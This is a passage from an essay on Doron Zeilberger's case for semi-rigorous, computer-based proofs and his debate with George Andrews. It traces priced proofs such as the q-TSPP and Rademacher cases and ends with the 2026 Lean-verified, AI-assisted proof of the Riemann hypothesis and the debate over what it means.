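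To get round this, Ekhad and Zeilberger used the determinant argument that the 1993 essay had lacked. For one of the identities, the program had to solve a system with eight unknowns, whose coefficients were large polynomials in n, x and z. But the proof requires only that a solution exists, which a determinant of zero shows, and a quick check that the resulting relation works for every positive whole number n. With three variables, the test values form a grid. If the determinant had degree at most 100 in each variable, for example, finding that it was zero at all 101 × 101 × 101 points (about a million) would complete the proof.

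A user of the program could check the whole grid for a rigorous proof, or a fraction of it for a faster, semi-rigorous one. Ekhad and Zeilberger stated a probability for the semi-rigorous version but did not calculate it. They give the certainty from the same setting as 99.9999% in one place and 99.999999% in another.

A full check took about a week per identity on their system. They ran it for one of the eighteen and saw no point in using the department's computers on the others. Instead, three years after Zeilberger's essay, they offered to prove any of the remaining seventeen for $300 each and display the donor's name beside the proof on the web.

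The twenty identities were not the evidence Andrews had asked for. The computer had not discovered them, and Ekhad and Zeilberger admitted they did not know how it could have found them from scratch. Most of them mattered mainly as steps towards the first. A week of computing was easily manageable, and Andrews had already proved all twenty, so a donor would only have been paying for a second proof.

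The price was based on one method, and it did not last once people found better ones. According to Ekhad and Zeilberger's web page for the paper, Dennis Stanton found a "human cure" by that November, and Axel Riese later made a simple observation that let the computer handle at least the original cases. Zeilberger added that future identities might still defeat Riese's speed-up.

Ekhad and Zeilberger argued that if the program had worked in 1994, Andrews would have had his proof at once and would never have found the other nineteen identities. They wrote that rivalry had been good for mathematics, though the argument about the future of mathematics was "unlikely to be resolved in our time". Dhar (2024), in *Pfaff's Method Revisited*, used Pfaff's method to prove a series of further identities and dedicated the paper to Andrews and Bruce Berndt for their 85th birthdays.

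### No settlement

Neither man is on record as conceding anything. Zeilberger wrote on his web page for the essay that the controversy would "seem comical to our grandchildren". He compared supporters of semi-rigorous mathematics to Hasidic Jews, whom the religious mainstream condemned as heretics in the eighteenth century and who are now a model of strict orthodoxy.

Zeilberger also kept disagreeing with Andrews in public. In Zeilberger (2012), *Opinion 121*, he complained that Andrews had rejected one of his papers as "only experimental". But he also praised Andrews personally. When Andrews turned 70, Zeilberger (2008), in *Opinion 93*, called him an ideological "enemy" who believed in human supremacy, and also one of the nicest and kindest people he knew. The same tribute describes Andrews as a "reluctant revolutionary", a phrase that became the title of a 2013 lecture, Zeilberger's *George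 Eyre Andrews (b. Dec. 4, 1938)*. In the lecture's abstract, Zeilberger ranked Andrews's pioneering work with computer algebra above all his other work, and said that Andrews did not realize its full impact.

Andrews did recognize the importance of the tools. When Mansour asked him in 2021 for the most influential results in combinatorics of the past thirty years, he chose the algorithms behind computer algebra packages, for their "immense impact across the subject". Asked whether he feels that something is true before he has a proof, he said that every research mathematician does, except possibly those who study very large infinities, and that people deny it only for fear of seeming unsophisticated at cocktail parties. Andrews did not discuss semi-rigorous mathematics in the interview, and his answers were not a move towards it. He had been working on and off for three years on an identity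 that Shashank Kanade and Matthew Russell had found with a computer program. The work had led him to several other theorems that pleased him, but he still called the identity a conjecture and said he was no closer to proving it than in 2018.

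## Has certainty become too expensive? The evidence since 1994

In 2008 Zeilberger finally had a serious example of a theorem with a price, a conjecture made by Andrews. Three years later Zeilberger helped to refute another well-known conjecture by computation alone. The two cases show how mathematicians respond when they are offered near-certain results.

### A price of $10 million

The first conjecture concerns stacks of unit cubes in the corner of a box. A stack is totally symmetric if it stays the same when length, width and height trade places. A cube at (1,1,2) must therefore come with cubes at (1,2,1) and (2,1,1), and such a group is called an orbit. A 2 × 2 × 2 box has room for four orbits, of 1, 3, 3 and 1 cubes. Each can go in only after the one before it, so there are five symmetric stacks, with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 orbits. Adding q^m for each stack with m orbits gives 1 + q + q² +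 q³ + q⁴.

Around 1983 Andrews and David Robbins independently conjectured a formula for this sum in a box of any size n. It is the product of the fractions

(1 − q^(i+j+k−1)) / (1 − q^(i+j+k−2))

over all whole numbers with 1 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ k ≤ n. For n = 2 the four fractions cancel down to (1 − q⁵)/(1 − q), which is the five-term sum above. John Stembridge proved the case q = 1, which simply counts the stacks, in 1995. The general formula is the q-TSPP conjecture, and nobody had proved it by 2008.

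Soichi Okada had shown that the conjecture would follow from a formula for certain determinants. To prove that formula, Kauers and colleagues needed a function B(n,j) that satisfied three conditions for every n. They calculated B for small n and fitted a recurrence, a rule that gives each value from earlier ones, by solving the system with 440 unknowns. They had good evidence that the recurrence was right but had not shown that the conditions held for every n. They checked the first 30 cases with q left as a variable and the first 100 with q replaced by numbers. In theory, checking some finite number of cases would be enough, but they could not work out that number and guessed that it was below 400.

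This was very close to what Zeilberger had described in 1993. A known procedure would settle the question, and the evidence was strong. The paper ended with an offer to fill in the details for $10 million and a suggestion that people could otherwise wait twenty years for better computers.

The journal *Séminaire Lotharingien de Combinatoire* was willing to publish the paper if the three mathematicians changed the title, which began "A Proof", and toned down the claim. Its editors and referees pointed out that the plan might still fail, which would leave no proof at all. The mathematicians replied that it was far more likely that the editors did not exist, and withdrew the paper. In a talk in February 2009 Zeilberger called looking for fully rigorous proofs "a huge waste of time and money". But that June one of his co-authors, Koutschan (2009), described the conjecture as "still open" in *Eliminating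 Human Insight* and said they were working on it. The journal had objected to the word "proof" rather than to the mathematics, and Koutschan seems to have used the word as the editors did.

Koutschan, Kauers and Zeilberger published the rigorous proof online in February 2010, about eighteen months after the semi-rigorous one, in *Proof of George Andrews's and David Robbins's q-TSPP Conjecture*. On their web page for the paper, *A Proof Of George Andrews' and David Robbins' q-TSPP Conjecture* (2010), they complain that the earlier version had "failed to impress anyone". They credit Koutschan with cutting the computation from an apparent fifty years on a future computer to a couple of weeks on an ordinary one. Andrews handled the paper as editor for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published it in 2011. The paper later won the American Mathematical Society's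 Robbins Prize.

The simplest of the three conditions, that B(n,n) = 1 for every n, shows how a finite check can cover infinitely many cases. The computer derived a rule that gives each value of B(n,n) from the seven before it. The constant sequence 1, 1, 1, … satisfies the same rule, so checking that the first seven values are 1 proves that all the others are too. The last condition similarly reduced to checking twelve cases. The team had already checked thirty in 2008, but without the rule they could not know that twelve were enough. The data certifying these rules take up as much as 7 gigabytes, or more than a million printed pages, but checking them takes only routine algebra.

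Andrews had asked for an important identity that a computer had discovered but Zeilberger's algorithm could not prove. This one mattered in combinatorics, and for eighteen months it was too expensive to prove. But people, not a computer, had discovered it, and it was then proved without anyone paying the $10 million or waiting twenty years.

### Rademacher's conjecture

The second case concerned a conjecture by Hans Rademacher, Andrews's doctoral adviser, in a book that Rademacher's students published in 1973, after his death. It is about partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers in any order. The expression 1/((1−x)(1−x²)…(1−x^N)) encodes how many partitions each number has with at most N parts, and algebra can split it into simpler fractions. For N = 2,

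1/((1−x)(1−x²)) = (1/2)/(x−1)² − (1/4)/(x−1) + (1/4)/(x+1).

Rademacher had found a similar split for the infinite product, which encodes all partitions. He conjectured that as N grows, each coefficient in the finite version approaches the matching one in the infinite version. For example, the coefficient of 1/(x−1) is −1/4 at N = 2 and −17/72, about −0.236, at N = 3. Under the conjecture, it would approach −0.2929.

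Rademacher calculated this coefficient only up to N = 5, with one mistake. Andrews corrected the mistake in 2003 and went up to N = 8. Sills and Zeilberger found a much faster method and reached N = 1,000 in *Rademacher's infinite partial fraction conjecture is (almost certainly) false* (2011). At N = 25 the coefficient is within 0.000032 of Rademacher's value, which seems to support his conjecture. After that it starts to oscillate, peaking about every 32 steps, and each peak is eventually about eight times as high as the last.

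No finite list of values can prove that a sequence never settles down, and Sills and Zeilberger knew of no calculation that was certain to decide the matter. They therefore could not put a price on making their refutation certain. By the standard of the 1993 essay, the refutation was weaker than the semi-rigorous proof of the q-TSPP conjecture, although Zeilberger called the refutation "ABSOLUTELY CERTAIN" in the title of his complaint about how journals had treated it.

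By Zeilberger's account, three journals rejected the paper. Andrews turned it down for PNAS as "only experimental", soon after the journal published the rigorous q-TSPP proof he had edited. *Mathematics of Computation* found it interesting but "only computational". *Experimental Mathematics*, the journal Horgan had described in 1993, replied that it did not "ring with enduring significance". Zeilberger guessed that the real reason was again the lack of a proof. The *Journal of Difference Equations and Applications* published the paper in 2013, so some editors would accept strong numerical evidence under a title that said "almost certainly".

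In December 2013, Drmota and Gerhold (2013) rigorously disproved the conjecture in *Disproof of a conjecture by Rademacher on partial fractions*. They warned that in some problems the true behaviour shows up only at very large values, but proved that the computed pattern was real in this one. The swings have a period of about 31.96 and grow by a factor of about 8.81 per cycle, apart from a division by N² whose effect shrinks as N increases. This predicts a ratio of roughly 8.1 between the peaks at 739 and 771, and Sills and Zeilberger had measured 8.09. O'Sullivan (2015), in *Asymptotics for the partial fractions of the restricted partition generating function I*, independently disproved the conjecture by a different method and called Sills and Zeilberger's numerical evidence convincing.

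Unlike the q-TSPP formula, this result was discovered by a computer. But it was not an identity, and people proved it by classical methods within about two years. In both cases the computed evidence was right, which supports Zeilberger's judgement, though two results are too few to estimate how often such evidence fails. Other mathematicians found the evidence useful because it showed them what to prove.

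### Proofs that only look like proofs

Zeilberger contrasts near-certainty with the certainty of a full proof. In *Proofs for a price* (2024), the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli questions whether ordinary proofs provide that certainty. For her, an argument with a serious mistake was never a proof, even if people called it one. At any given time, mathematicians have "simil-proofs", arguments that trained people accept as proofs but that may still be wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before anyone found the gap. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, discovered in 2013 that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was false.

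This seems to help Zeilberger, because if every proof carries some risk, the difference between a rigorous result and a semi-rigorous one is a matter of degree. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, the sphere-packing problem that Hsiang had claimed to solve in 1990, took twelve referees years to check. They ended up 99% sure of it, compared with the 99.999% in Zeilberger's imagined abstract about Goldbach's conjecture.

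De Toffoli answers that mathematicians can reduce the risk with proof assistants. Hales and his collaborators completed a formal proof in 2014. A few years later Peter Scholze worried that only he and his co-author, Dustin Clausen, had read the details of a theorem their new theory depended on. Users of the proof assistant Lean formalized most of the argument in six months, and one of them, Johan Commelin, found a simpler version in the process. Scholze said the work had shown him why his own proof worked.

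She therefore reversed Zeilberger's forecast. In her imagined abstract, from about 2050, mathematicians have proved Goldbach's conjecture and checked the proof thoroughly, and verifying it formally would cost $1 million. The money would remove the small doubt that remains about an ordinary proof, whereas Zeilberger's $10 billion would have paid for finding a proof.

Zeilberger (2024), in *Opinion 189*, replied that she was, unfortunately, right about tomorrow, but that his own vision would prevail the day after tomorrow. He had already compared the enthusiasm for proof assistants to a story the physicist Richard Feynman told. Some young rabbis asked Feynman whether electricity was fire, and he was dismayed to learn that they only wanted to know whether they could use it on the Sabbath. Zeilberger thought mathematicians were likewise using computers to satisfy an old demand for rigorous proof,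 but he did not explain in his reply what would make them stop.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine reported that his attempts to get a readable version out of Claude had come to more than 250,000 pages. De Toffoli had imagined people paying to formalize an argument they could already read, but here the formal proof came first.

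In a proof assistant, a proof consists of small logical steps, and a fairly short program, the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. The check does not depend on whether the argument is plausible or interesting, who found it, or whether anyone understands it. People still have to make sure that the kernel is sound and that the theorem means what they think it means. De Toffoli had identified these as the two remaining sources of doubt.

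Lean's users dealt with both within a day. Their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four checks:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people rebuilt it without errors.
- The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that uses only Mathlib's definitions, in case the code had quietly redefined something.
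- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers went through an exported copy of it.

The last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in the number found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. He had just built a new checker, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee depends on the assumptions of standard set theory, which nearly all mathematicians already make.

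The first proof was much longer than it needed to be. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked both versions himself. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that six kernels accepted the shorter one after five hours.

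Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein is preparing a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with the help of AI. Its draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen unproved hypotheses. The number theorist Maksym Radziwill told Quanta Magazine that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the Lean proof "doesn't answer it at all". Ronald Graham told Horgan in 1993 that it would be discouraging to learn from a computer that the Riemann hypothesis was true but that nobody could understand the proof. Andrews had made a similar complaint about the computer's enormous polynomials. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has drafted a 940-page proof without AI, but he says it is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

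### What the proof means for the forecast

The proof fits Zeilberger's view of computers well. In 1993 he allowed two hundred years for the Riemann hypothesis to become trivial, and a computer helped to prove it thirty-three years later. In June 2026, five months before the proof, *Opinion 196* (Zeilberger 2026) predicted that AI would soon do all non-trivial mathematics. People would do mathematics for fun, as they play chess, except for perhaps fifty professional "grandmasters".

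In the same essay he hoped that computers would be wiser than people and give up the "human obsession with (alleged) absolute certainty". That has not happened so far. Mathematicians accepted the result because it came with a stricter check than any referee could perform. The hypothesis is an imperfect test, though, because even Zeilberger had thought certainty worth paying for in that case.

Less famous results are better evidence. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but had not yet needed to retract any that had one. AI can produce convincing arguments faster than anyone can read them, and some are wrong, so mathematicians have a practical reason to demand more rigour that Zeilberger did not anticipate. He expected computers to make certainty relatively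 expensive, but for many results they have made it cheaper.

### Truths with very long proofs

Zeilberger has a fallback argument that the Riemann proof does not affect. In *Opinion 141*, Zeilberger (2015) expected people to know at best that a proof of a deep statement exists, because the proof would be too complicated even for computers to find. The 2026 essay repeats the point for machines much cleverer than people, claiming that anything they can prove with certainty is trivial and that deep truths will only ever have a probability slightly below 1.

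The mathematical basis for this is sound as far as it goes. If every provable statement of n symbols had a proof no longer than some limit that a computer could calculate from n, a program could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. So whatever limit we calculate, some provable statements need longer proofs.

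Zeilberger credits the idea to Kurt Gödel and puts it more strongly, saying in 2024 that most short, decidable statements have very long proofs. The argument above shows only that such statements exist, not how common they are or whether anyone would care about them. When a reader asked Zeilberger for the source, he could not give one. The reader later passed on an answer from the logician Matthias Baaz, who pointed to statements of the form "no proof of a contradiction has length n", whose shortest proofs grow much faster than the statements do. But these statements are about proofs themselves, and anyone willing to assume that the system is consistent can deduce all of them at once.

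Zeilberger's case would be much stronger if somebody proved that a natural statement, one that mathematicians already cared about, had no proof short enough for any computer to write down. Weaker support would come from an important result that people relied on for decades without a rigorous proof because the computation remained too expensive, even with better algorithms. The q-TSPP conjecture looked like a candidate for eighteen months. An open conjecture such as Goldbach's is not much evidence either way, since it may have a short proof that nobody has found.

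On the other hand, each old and important problem that turns out to have a manageable proof makes the fallback less plausible. Such proofs can't refute it, because Zeilberger counts a statement as trivial once somebody has proved it. By that definition, no deep theorem can ever have a full proof, whatever computers achieve. To make the fallback a testable forecast, he would have to name some deep statements in advance and accept that he was wrong if anyone proved them.
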